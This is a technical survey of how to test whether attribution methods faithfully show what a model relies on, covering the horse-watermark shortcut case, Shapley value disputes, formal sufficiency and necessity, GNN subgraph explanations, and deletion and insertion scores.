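# Testing whether feature and subgraph attributions show what a model uses

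## Attributions, and why they are read as signs of pattern-based behaviour

Feature attribution methods aim to explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by assigning an importance value to each part of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph, each word of a sentence, or each atom or bond of a molecule. Developers and auditors use these values to find out which parts of the input a prediction depends on. In particular, they hope to catch models that reach right answers through a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. For example, one well-known image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag.

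### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a larger and more varied image collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses an image's local textures into one long list of numbers and applies a linear rule to it. The two performed almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks true cases above the rest, was 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier, so the scores gave no sign that the two worked differently.

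The researchers then computed heatmaps, images that use colour to mark the pixels that matter most to a prediction. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, where the photograph had a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse images in the benchmark had such a tag at the bottom or bottom left. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) traces the tags to an automatic crawl of Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a watermark. The benchmark's organisers and users did not notice the tags for years.

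To confirm what the heatmap suggested, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the photographs. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. They also pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The classifier had correctly found no horse in the original picture, but it detected one in the edited version. So the tag was needed for the prediction in one picture and enough to produce it in another, although the meadow may have helped. The published edits cover only a few images, but the average heatmap for the whole class was also concentrated in the corner where the tag appears.

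The classifier's design helps explain the result. It divides each image into areas and represents each area with its own set of numbers, so a linear rule can easily put its weight on one corner. The training set was also small and lacked variety.

Researchers call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he did not see a face. The network in the horse study had a similar flaw. It accepts only square images, so photographs were padded at the borders. The padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue, and the network learned to treat it as evidence for "aeroplane". People who looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes missed this. The researchers found it only when they grouped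 the heatmaps by computer, and when they then changed the padding, the network's output changed substantially.

### Scores, attributions and explanation subsets

An attribution explains one number, called the score and written $s(x)$ for an input $x$. A classifier computes a number for each class, usually a probability or a logit (the raw value that the model converts into a probability), and the score is the number for the prediction under study. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) holds the class fixed when the input changes. If the model predicts "horse", $s$ remains the score for "horse" even on an edited picture that the model classifies as a car.

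The attribution is a list $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$ with one value for each of the $d$ parts of the input. People often want only the set of parts that matter, called the explanation subset $S$. It usually consists of the $k$ parts with the highest values, for some chosen $k$. The remaining parts form the complement.

In the horse photograph, the parts are pixels and $S$ is the patch that holds the tag. In text, the parts are words or pieces of words. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a model that checks a claim against a passage of evidence, where the most important words could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". The prediction may depend on the match between "Rodney" in the claim and "Rodney" in the evidence, but separate values for single words cannot express a match.

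A molecule is a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are bonds. Here the explanation subset is a subgraph, a set of nodes and edges such as the nitrogen atom, two oxygen atoms and connecting bonds of a nitro group (NO2). Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, argue that structure matters more in graphs than single nodes, because the function of a molecule or biological network is closely tied to its substructures and a single node may mean nothing on its own.

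Models that read molecules are often graph neural networks (GNNs), which work by message passing. In the formulation of Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, each atom $a$ starts with a vector $h_a^0$ that describes it. In every round $t$ the atom adds up the messages from its neighbours $N(a)$ and updates its vector:

$$h_a^{t+1} = U_t\Big(h_a^t, \; \sum_{b \in N(a)} M_t(h_a^t, h_b^t, e_{ab})\Big)$$

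Here $e_{ab}$ describes the bond between atom $a$ and its neighbour $b$, and the GNN learns the message function $M_t$ and the update function $U_t$ from data. After the last round, a readout function combines the vectors of all atoms into a prediction for the molecule. Each round carries information across one bond, so after three rounds an atom's vector reflects atoms up to three bonds away. We can't read a nitro group's contribution from the vectors of its own atoms, because the group also influences the vectors of nearby atoms.

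### Ways to produce an attribution

**Gradients.** The simplest method computes $\partial s / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes when part $i$ changes slightly. It takes little compute, but it fails where the score has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example $s(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the score by about 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is about 0.034, so the feature looks almost irrelevant. Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse heatmaps, also works backwards through the model. It divides the score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels, whose values sum to the score.

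In **occlusion**, the experimenter covers a patch of the input with a replacement value, such as grey, and records how far the score drops. Repeating this across the image gives a map of the drops. The method needs no access to the model's internals. However, it tests one patch at a time, so if a photograph carried the copyright tag twice, covering either copy alone might not lower the score.

**Shapley values.** These come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. The parts of the input enter an empty input one by one, in some order $\pi$, and part $i$ earns the change in score at the moment it enters. Its Shapley value is the average over all orders:

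$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi) \right]$$

where $P_i^\pi$ is the set of parts that entered before $i$, and $v$ is the score when only the listed parts are present, measured from the score of the empty input. Take a model that multiplies two features, $s = x_1 x_2$, with both equal to 1 and with 0 standing for absence. Each feature receives a Shapley value of ½. Occlusion gives each of them 1, because removing either one destroys the whole score. Neither calculation contains a mistake; they measure different things. Exact Shapley values take $2^d$ evaluations, which is generally out of reach beyond about 20 features, so in practice software estimates them from samples.

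**Learned masks.** Another approach is to search directly for a small subset that preserves the prediction. GNNExplainer (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) gives each edge of the graph a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights by gradient descent to preserve the GNN's prediction on the weighted graph, with a penalty for large explanations, then drops the edges with low weights. Formally, it seeks the subgraph $G_S$ that minimises the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid G = G_S)$, the model's remaining uncertainty about the label given only $G_S$. Yuan and colleagues warn that fractional weights may bring new meaning or noise into the graph (the GNN was not trained on bonds at 40% strength, for example).

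In some models, one component selects part of the input and another predicts from that part alone, so the selected part serves as a built-in explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against assuming that such explanations are correct by design, and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof. Their example is attention, the weights by which a language model combines information from different words. Researchers had treated these weights as a ready-made explanation until later work cast doubt on them. Selection is also a problem because the selecting component reads the whole input, so its choice can itself carry information about the label.

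### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution method always returns a result, which may look sensible even if it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does on a given input, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

Jacovi and Goldberg use an imaginary system to show that neither user performance nor human approval can measure faithfulness. The system highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with these highlights because the nicer-looking ones accompany correct answers, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human-made "gold" explanations as a standard,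 because these describe what a model ought to do.

Work on molecules shows how easily plausibility and faithfulness are confused in practice. MUTAG is a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Chemists know that carbon rings and nitro groups tend to be mutagenic. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), which introduces the method SubgraphX, notes that the dataset has no true explanations and so judges the results by this chemical knowledge. SubgraphX does well because it picks out carbon rings, which is evidence that its explanations are plausible. If the GNN relied on some quirk of the dataset instead, a faithful explanation would point to the quirk and do badly by this standard.

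Faithfulness matters most when an explanation is used as evidence. Shanklin and colleagues mention a developer who uses an explanation of a wrong prediction to find and correct a model's reliance on a spurious feature. An unfaithful explanation would hide the source of the error and lead the developer to correct the wrong thing.

The definition needs more detail before anyone can test it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions. The attribution must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes under a stated family of interventions on the input, and training must have prepared the model for the resulting inputs. Faithfulness in this sense is relative to the interventions and comes in degrees, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that a perfectly faithful explanation will probably never exist. The size of the explanation also matters,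 because the full input is a faithful explanation too but tells the user nothing, as *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of GNNs, points out.

### From a heatmap to a verdict

When people look at a heatmap and conclude that a model has taken a shortcut, they reason roughly as follows:

1. The attribution names the subset $S$ as the part of the input on which the prediction rests.
2. The attribution is faithful.
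3. $S$ holds only a superficial pattern, and not the content that should decide the case.
4. Therefore the model's behaviour on this input is pattern-based: the prediction follows from the presence of the pattern.

Premise 1 only states what the method returned and the rule that turned its values into a subset. Premise 3 is a judgement about the task. It is easy to make for a copyright tag, which has nothing to do with horses, but can be much harder in other cases. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) tested a GNN trained on MUTAG with six sets of 1,000 artificial graphs, which contained from zero to five nitro groups and were otherwise built alike. The GNN's confidence that a graph was a mutagen rose with the number of nitro groups, even though the rest of the graph followed a geometric rule rather than chemistry. The model clearly responds to nitro groups, but whether this is a shortcut depends on how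 much else a chemist would want to know about the molecule, which an attribution cannot show.

The conclusion applies to only one input, because the same model can rely on a shortcut for one photograph and not for another. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps of horse images and found four strategies in the Fisher vector classifier. Two relied on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. The third relied on hurdles and other show-jumping equipment, and the fourth on the horse and rider.

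Most of the difficulty lies in premise 2. Attribution methods often contradict each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some attribution maps also barely depend on the model. Researchers replaced the weights of image classifiers with random values and found that guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, still produced visually similar maps. These maps therefore cannot be evidence of what the classifiers had learned.

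Nor can anyone check an attribution against the right answer, because there is no record of what a trained model used. *Zorro* (2021), a study of GNN explanations, compares the search for such a record to asking the model what it was thinking. Researchers have tried to solve this problem with artificial graphs in which a known motif determines the label. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) examines a popular example, a house-shaped motif of five nodes, and finds that a square or a triangle leads to the correct prediction nearly as reliably. The GNN may have learned to use only the triangle, in which case an explanation that correctly identifies the triangle would be marked down. Experiments with planted cues therefore have to establish separately what the model relies on, because it may differ from what determined the labels.

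Agreement among heatmaps does not show that the model uses the highlighted features either. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) revisited the PASCAL horse photographs with a type of network that yields many heatmaps for one image, and 95% of them gave the watermark high importance. This shows that the attribution is stable, but a method with a systematic error would be stable too. The original horse study was convincing because it edited the photographs and measured the model's response, without relying on the heatmap. Tests of premise 2 generalise this step by removing either the explanation subset or the rest of the input and measuring the score. How to interpret the result depends on whether "using" a part of the input means that the part is necessary for the prediction or sufficient for it.

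## What it means for a model to use part of its input

Erasing the copyright tag tested whether it was necessary for the answer "horse", and pasting it elsewhere tested whether it was sufficient. A part of an input can have either property without the other, and both need exact definitions before anyone can test them.

### Exact definitions

Let $f(x)$ be the class the model predicts for input $x$, let $S$ be the explanation subset, and let $\bar{S}$ be its complement. Let $Z$ be the set of replacements $z$ that a tester allows. The tester combines $x$ and $z$ into a hybrid input. The hybrid $(x_S; z_{\bar{S}})$ keeps the original values in $S$ and takes the rest from $z$. The hybrid $(z_S; x_{\bar{S}})$ does the reverse.

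$S$ is sufficient for the prediction if

$$f(x_S; z_{\bar{S}}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z \in Z,$$

and $S$ is necessary if

$$f(z_S; x_{\bar{S}}) \neq f(x) \quad \text{for every } z \in Z \text{ with } z_S \neq x_S.$$

If the output is a number, the tester must also say how large a difference counts as a change. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) treats two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen $\delta$.

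These definitions are strict because they cover every allowed replacement. Under a weaker definition, $S$ is necessary if at least one allowed change to it alters the prediction. $S$ is sufficient exactly when its complement is not necessary in this weaker sense, meaning that no allowed change to the complement alters the prediction. A single allowed edit outside $S$ that alters the prediction therefore refutes a claim that $S$ is sufficient.

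Both properties depend on $Z$. Suppose a model answers "bird" only when it finds both feathers and a beak. Feathers are sufficient if $Z$ contains only real animals, because every feathered animal has a beak, but not if the tester can remove the beak and keep the feathers. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) restricts its definition to inputs that satisfy known constraints. Létoffé and colleagues also consider a version that checks only a finite sample, such as the training data. This check is fast, but it can also be too easy to pass, because $S$ counts as sufficient by default if no other input in the sample has the same values on $S$.

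Restricting $Z$ to realistic inputs seems sensible for a developer who cares about ordinary use, but a shortcut and the proper content may always occur together in such inputs. If every horse picture had a tag and no other picture did, both the tag and the horse would count as sufficient, and only an unrealistic picture could show which one the classifier responds to.

### Three readings of sufficiency

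Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three kinds of sufficient subset by what happens to the complement:

- Baseline sufficiency sets the complement to one fixed value, such as black pixels or the mask token of a language model.
- Probabilistic sufficiency draws the complement at random from a stated distribution and requires the prediction to survive with probability at least $1-\delta$.
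- Robust sufficiency requires the prediction to survive every assignment in a stated domain. The domain may include all possible values or only those close to the original input.

These readings can disagree even for a small model. Suppose a model has five on/off features and outputs 1 if $x_1$ is on and the other four are not all on. For the input $(1,0,0,0,0)$, the output is 1. $x_1$ alone is sufficient for this output if the other four features are fixed at 0, but not if they are fixed at 1. If they are set by independent fair coin flips, the output stays at 1 in 15 of 16 cases, or about 94%, so $x_1$ is sufficient with $\delta = 0.1$ but not with $\delta = 0.05$. Under the robust reading, $x_1$ is not sufficient, because one of the 16 assignments changes the output.

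A removal test that replaces the rest of the input with grey therefore provides little evidence about what the model would do with other replacements. Whether a rare exception matters depends on the purpose. Bassan and colleagues recommend the robust reading for safety-critical systems, where a single counterexample may be crucial.

Bassan and colleagues prove that, for commonly used neural networks with ReLU activations, finding the smallest sufficient subset is NP-complete under the baseline reading. Theorists believe the robust reading belongs to a harder class, because even checking one candidate requires verifying that the network's output stays the same under every change to the rest of the input. Approximating the size of the smallest subset is also intractable in the worst case. Practical methods therefore rely on heuristics and may return subsets that are too large or not sufficient.

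### Four small models

For a model with two on/off cues, a four-row truth table gives the model's output for every possible input.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | OR | AND | XOR (exactly one) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The OR function describes redundant cues, such as the doubled copyright tag that occlusion can miss. At the input (1,1), each cue is sufficient for the output and neither is necessary, but setting both to 0 changes the output. The pair is therefore necessary if the only allowed change sets both cues to 0, but not if one of them may change alone.

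With AND at (1,1), each cue is necessary and neither is sufficient, the reverse of OR. A test that keeps only one cue will therefore find it insufficient, even though the model depends on it. Whether a cue is necessary or sufficient depends on the input as well as the model. At (0,0), AND behaves as OR does at (1,1), because either zero is enough to keep the output at 0.

XOR is a harder case for removal tests. At (1,1) the output is 0, and changing either cue alone turns it to 1, so each cue is necessary. But setting both to 0 leaves the output at 0, so a tester who removes the complete explanation sees no change even though the model depends on both cues. Similarly, masking both mentions of "Rodney" in the fact-checking example leaves two blanks that still match.

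The last column shows a model that responds to absence, like a classifier that labels a scan healthy when it finds no lesion. At (0,0) the output is 1, both cues are necessary, and the pair is sufficient. But a test that replaces cues with 0 changes nothing, because they are already 0. The tester has to add a cue to reveal the dependence. Heatmaps are similarly limited, because the scan has no lesion to highlight.

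### Minimal sufficient reasons

Adding parts to a sufficient subset never makes it insufficient, and the whole input is always sufficient. To get informative explanations, researchers therefore look for minimal sufficient subsets, which stop being sufficient if any part is removed. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that these are also called abductive explanations, sufficient reasons or prime implicant explanations. The last name comes from Boolean logic, where an implicant is a set of conditions that guarantees an output, and a prime implicant has no redundant conditions. Each minimal sufficient subset can be read as a rule of the form "if these features have these values, the model predicts this class".

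One prediction can have several such reasons. For example, the function "$x_1$, or both $x_2$ and $x_3$" has two minimal reasons at the input (1,1,1), $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$, which differ in size. An algorithm that starts from the full input and discards whatever it can will end at $\{x_2, x_3\}$ if it tries $x_1$ first, and at $\{x_1\}$ if it tries $x_2$ first. If $x_1$ is a copyright tag and the other two features are a horse and a rider, this order determines whether a user sees a shortcut or a sound reason. Both explanations are correct, but neither shows that the features it leaves out play no role.

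The full set of minimal reasons is more informative. Researchers call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal reason, and irrelevant otherwise. In this example all three features are relevant, but none appears in every reason, so changing one alone cannot alter the output. *ExplAIner* (2026) shows that a feature is relevant exactly when some sufficient subset contains it and stops being sufficient without it, so researchers can establish relevance without listing all the minimal reasons.

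The minimal subsets whose change can flip the prediction, known as contrastive explanations, are $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_1, x_3\}$. Every sufficient subset must share a feature with each of them. Otherwise, the prediction could flip while the sufficient subset stayed fixed. The minimal sufficient subsets and the contrastive explanations therefore determine each other, and they contain the same features overall.

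### The dispute over Shapley values

Relevance has an exact definition, so attributions can be tested against it. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, show that Shapley values can fail this test by ranking an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. They examine the definition behind SHAP, the best-known tool of this kind. Under that definition, the value of a set of features is the model's average output when those features are fixed and the rest vary.

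The later version of the article, *Explainability is Not a Game*, illustrates this with a decision tree that a college uses to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The tree predicts one activity for every honours student. Among the others, it predicts four for arts students from non-urban households, seven for arts students from urban households, and none for students of humanities or sciences. The student whose prediction is to be explained is an urban honours student of sciences, who is predicted to take up one activity. All honours students get this prediction and no other students do, so honours status is the only relevant feature.

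The Shapley calculation treats all 12 combinations of features as equally likely. The average output is 17/12 with nothing fixed, 5/3 with "urban" fixed, and 1/2 with "sciences" fixed or with both fixed. Once honours status is fixed, the average is always 1. Its Shapley value weights the changes it makes in these four situations:

$$\tfrac13\left(1-\tfrac{17}{12}\right) + \tfrac16\left(1-\tfrac53\right) + \tfrac16\left(1-\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac13\left(1-\tfrac12\right) = 0$$

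Honours status, the only feature that matters, thus gets a value of zero, while "urban" gets about 0.08 and "sciences" gets −0.5. If the two predictions for arts students without honours change from four and seven to two and three, honours status moves to the top of the ranking with about 0.28, even though the predictions for honours students stay the same.

To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four variables. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one for at least one input. This happened in about 10% of all pairs of function and input. Most Boolean functions don't resemble trained models, so neither figure is an error rate for practice. But the problem also appears in classifiers published by others. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) found it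 for 151 of the 768 possible inputs of a medical decision tree that uses symptoms such as vomiting and neck stiffness.

One defence of Shapley values is that they are meant to divide up the gap between this prediction and the average one, here $1 - 17/12 = -5/12$. Studying sciences helps explain why the prediction is below average, because it rules out the arts, the only field with high predictions. On this view, −0.5 is a reasonable value. The zero for honours status is harder to defend, since it comes from positive and negative changes that cancel. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes this cancellation as a general limitation of Shapley values for single predictions. Even on this defence, the values do not show what secures the prediction, which is what someone looking for a shortcut wants to know.

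A better defence of SHAP in the student example is that the result depends on the choice of score. The calculation treats the classes as numbers, so a prediction of seven weighs more than a prediction of four. If the score is instead 1 for the class "one activity" and 0 for every other class, honours status gets 0.5 and the other features get nothing. Marques-Silva and Huang name the use of class values as one cause of the problem. The other cause, averaging over all subsets of features, remains even when the output is already 0 or 1. One of their Boolean functions outputs 1 if $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of three other features is 1. At (0,0,0,0), those three features guarantee an output of 0 whatever $x_1$ is, yet $x_1$ gets a value of 0.17 and each of the others gets −0.12.

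Researchers also disagree about how to average over the missing features. The original definition of SHAP lets them vary as they do in data that share the fixed values. Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the missing features should vary independently of the fixed values, because dropping a feature is an intervention. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most common software packages now do this. The choice matters when features are correlated. It does not fix the problem in the examples above, because the features there are independent and both methods give the same averages.

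The critics have since proposed a repair that keeps the Shapley formula. Létoffé and colleagues give a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it is not. In the student example, honours status then gets 1 and the other features get 0. They compared this method's feature rankings with SHAP's, using a score of 1 for a perfect match between the top features. The average score was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers and about zero on images of handwritten digits. Their implementation tested sufficiency only against sampled inputs, so the comparison shows that the methods differ but not which one describes the models better.

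At the input (1,1), even the repaired values give each cue ½ under both OR and AND. One number per feature therefore cannot show whether two cues are interchangeable or work only together.

### The smallest subgraph and the faithful one

Redundant cues cause the same difficulty for explanations of GNNs. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) study GNNs with a built-in subgraph extractor in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*. They prove that several common training objectives favour the smallest subgraph that yields the same label as the full graph. The proof assumes perfect accuracy and an extractor that either keeps or drops each edge. They expect the finding to also apply to GNNExplainer and similar methods.

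They compare this smallest subgraph with a faithful one, which in their usage is both sufficient and necessary. Let $p$ be the probability that a random change to the complement alters the label, and let $q$ be the same probability for a change to the explanation. Then

$$\text{Suf} = e^{-p}, \qquad \text{Nec} = 1 - e^{-q},$$

and the degree of faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two, which is zero whenever Nec is zero. Suf ranges from about 0.37 to 1 and Nec from 0 to about 0.63. The fidelity scores common in research on GNNs rest on the same two ideas.

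Suppose a model answers "yes" if a graph contains a red node, and a graph has five of them. (Azzolin and colleagues use a similar example, "contains an edge".) The smallest subgraph with the right label is a single red node. No change to the rest of the graph can change the answer, so Suf is 1. But deleting that node leaves four others, so Nec is 0 and so is the degree of faithfulness. Nec can rise above 0 only if the explanation includes all five red nodes, and its value then depends heavily on how the random changes are made. If they always delete the whole explanation, Nec reaches 0.63. If they delete each node with probability ½, all five disappear in only one case out of 32, and Nec is about 0.03.

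The single red node is still a good explanation for some purposes. This model is an OR over five cues, so each red node is a minimal sufficient reason. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the smallest subgraph is always such a reason when the label depends on the presence of a motif, such as a nitro group in a molecule. This subgraph correctly shows a user what can trigger the answer. A user who wants to change the answer needs the full set of cues, which can be very large and is the entire graph when the label is "contains an edge".

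For other tasks, the smallest subgraph can be misleading. Suppose a model checks whether every node has a neighbour, and its input is a graph of three nodes in which only two are connected. The answer is "no" because of the third node. But any node on its own has no neighbour, so each of the three is a smallest subgraph with the label "no", and the explanation may therefore point to a node that does have a neighbour in the full graph. When the answer is "yes", the smallest subgraph is a single edge, as it is for the model that only checks whether there is an edge, so these explanations do not distinguish the two models.

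Some rules cannot be expressed as a subgraph. In one experiment, a GNN had to decide whether red or blue nodes were more frequent. Azzolin and colleagues added a component that applies a simple linear rule to the node features. Accuracy stayed at 99% to 100% with the subgraph component switched off, but fell to 50%, no better than guessing, with the linear rule switched off. The weights of the linear rule showed that the GNN was comparing the two colours, which the subgraph explanations did not show.

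### Dependence and internal route

All these definitions consider only the model's inputs and outputs. Under them, a model uses part of its input if the output depends on that part, within the allowed changes. People often mean instead that the part plays a role in the computation that produced the answer. The decision tree for students checks honours status first and stops if the answer is yes, so it never reads an honours student's field of study. A neural network could produce the same output as the tree for every input but combine all three features at every step, with the effects of the two features other than honours status cancelling out for honours students. Their outputs are identical, so every test in this section gives the same result for both models. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine or alter the intermediate steps of the computation.

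## Deletion and insertion curves

To strictly establish sufficiency or necessity, researchers would have to try every allowed replacement. This is impossible for a photograph with tens of thousands of pixels, so most use a test that needs less computation. They choose one way of removing parts, remove the parts from highest to lowest attributed importance, and record the score after each step. If the attribution ranks the parts correctly, the score should fall quickly at the start. The test measures the quality of the whole ranking, so researchers don't have to choose a size for the explanation subset.

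### Pixel flipping

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) described an early version, pixel flipping, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They used a neural network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. Pixel values ran from −1 for white to 1 for black, and flipping a pixel multiplied its value by −1. On average over all ten digits, flipping the highest-ranked pixels first made the score for the true digit fall fast, until the network recognised a different digit. The score fell much more slowly when they started with the pixels whose attributed values were closest to zero.

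Flipping can add black pixels as well as remove them, so it also detects when a model depends on pixels being blank. A handwritten 3 has no strokes closing its left side, and some of the blank pixels there had high values in the heatmaps. Flipping the highest-ranked pixels turned a 3 into an 8.

The pixels of a photograph have no natural opposite. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, therefore replaced small regions with random colours. Their procedure starts with the original image $x^{(0)}$ and a ranking of its regions. At step $k$, it replaces the region ranked $k$-th, which gives the image $x^{(k)}$. After $L$ steps, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop in the score:

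$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left[ s(x^{(0)}) - s(x^{(k)}) \right]$$

A higher AOPC is better. Samek and colleagues averaged it over 5,040 photographs from each of three collections, replacing 100 regions of 9 × 9 pixels, or 15.7% of each image. Layer-wise relevance propagation did best on all three collections. On one of them, heatmaps based on plain gradients did worse than a random ranking. This comparison matters because the model's score usually falls when enough of the image is replaced, in any order. Sarpong and Commey also compare the curves with a random order.

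Removing parts in this order, "most relevant first", mainly tests the top of the ranking. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) pairs it with "least relevant first", which starts from the bottom. With a good ranking, the score then stays high for longer, so a larger area under the curve is better.

### The deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the test the form that is now standard for images. Their deletion score takes four steps:

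1. Record the score for the original image.
2. Set the next batch of pixels to zero, starting with the most important, and record the score again.
3. Repeat until the whole image is zero.
4. Plot the score against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve. Lower is better.

The insertion score works in the other direction:

1. Record the score for a heavily blurred copy of the image.
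2. Restore the next batch of original pixels, starting with the most important, and record the score again.
3. Repeat until the image is complete.
4. Compute the area under the curve. Higher is better.

If $s_0, \dots, s_n$ are the recorded scores and straight lines join the points, both areas come from the same formula:

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{s_0}{2} + s_1 + \dots + s_{n-1} + \frac{s_n}{2}\right)$$

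Each point on the insertion curve tests whether the top-ranked pixels are sufficient in the baseline sense, and each point on the deletion curve tests whether they are necessary in the weak sense. If both use the same replacement value, insertion produces the same images as removing the least relevant pixels first, but in reverse order.

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to measure faithfulness rather than plausibility. If a classifier recognised cars by the road beneath them, a heatmap that highlighted the road could score well. They used the scores to evaluate their own attribution method, also called RISE, which shows the model thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and gives each pixel the model's average score on the copies in which that pixel was visible. For the image classifier ResNet50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727. LIME, which fits a simple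 linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input, had 0.122 and 0.694.

Whether a high or low area under the curve is better depends on what the tester records. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) tracks the probability that the predicted label flips instead of the probability of the label, so a high area is good for deletion and a low area is good for insertion.

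### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text

For text, researchers mostly use two scores that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed as part of a benchmark of seven datasets. Let $r$ be the rationale, the set of words singled out as important, and let $x \setminus r$ be the text without them. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(r).$$

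A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model loses confidence when the rationale is removed, and low sufficiency, meaning the model keeps its confidence when given only the rationale. The name "sufficiency" is easy to misread, since a higher score means the rationale is less sufficient.

If a method gives every word a value, the tester has to decide how many words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues compute each score with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words as the rationale, then average the results. This average is a coarse version of the AOPC that concentrates on the top of the ranking.

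On movie reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for randomly chosen words. Attention weights had a lower comprehensiveness than LIME, 0.129, and so were less faithful by this measure, but their rationales were more plausible because they agreed better with the words that people had marked as evidence.

The two scores can also disagree. On a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention scored better than random words on comprehensiveness (0.105 to 0.081) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 to 0.487). The rule that lower sufficiency is better also becomes doubtful below zero. On one question-answering dataset, LIME's sufficiency score was −0.154, which means that the model was more confident given the rationale alone than given the full text. Such a rationale does not preserve the model's original behaviour,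 yet it gets a better score than one that preserves it exactly.

### How redundancy sets the two scores against each other

Deletion and insertion can favour different rankings even if both use the same replacement value. Suppose an input has four parts, A, B, C and D. The score is 0.1, plus 0.5 if A or B is present, plus 0.3 if C is present. D has no effect. The full input scores 0.9 and the empty one 0.1.

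| Test and order | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: A, C, B, D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| Deletion: A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.475 |
| Insertion: A, C, B, D | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| Insertion: A, B, C, D | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

For example, the area in the top row is ¼ × (0.45 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.525. Both rankings do better than a random order, which averages about 0.60 in each test.

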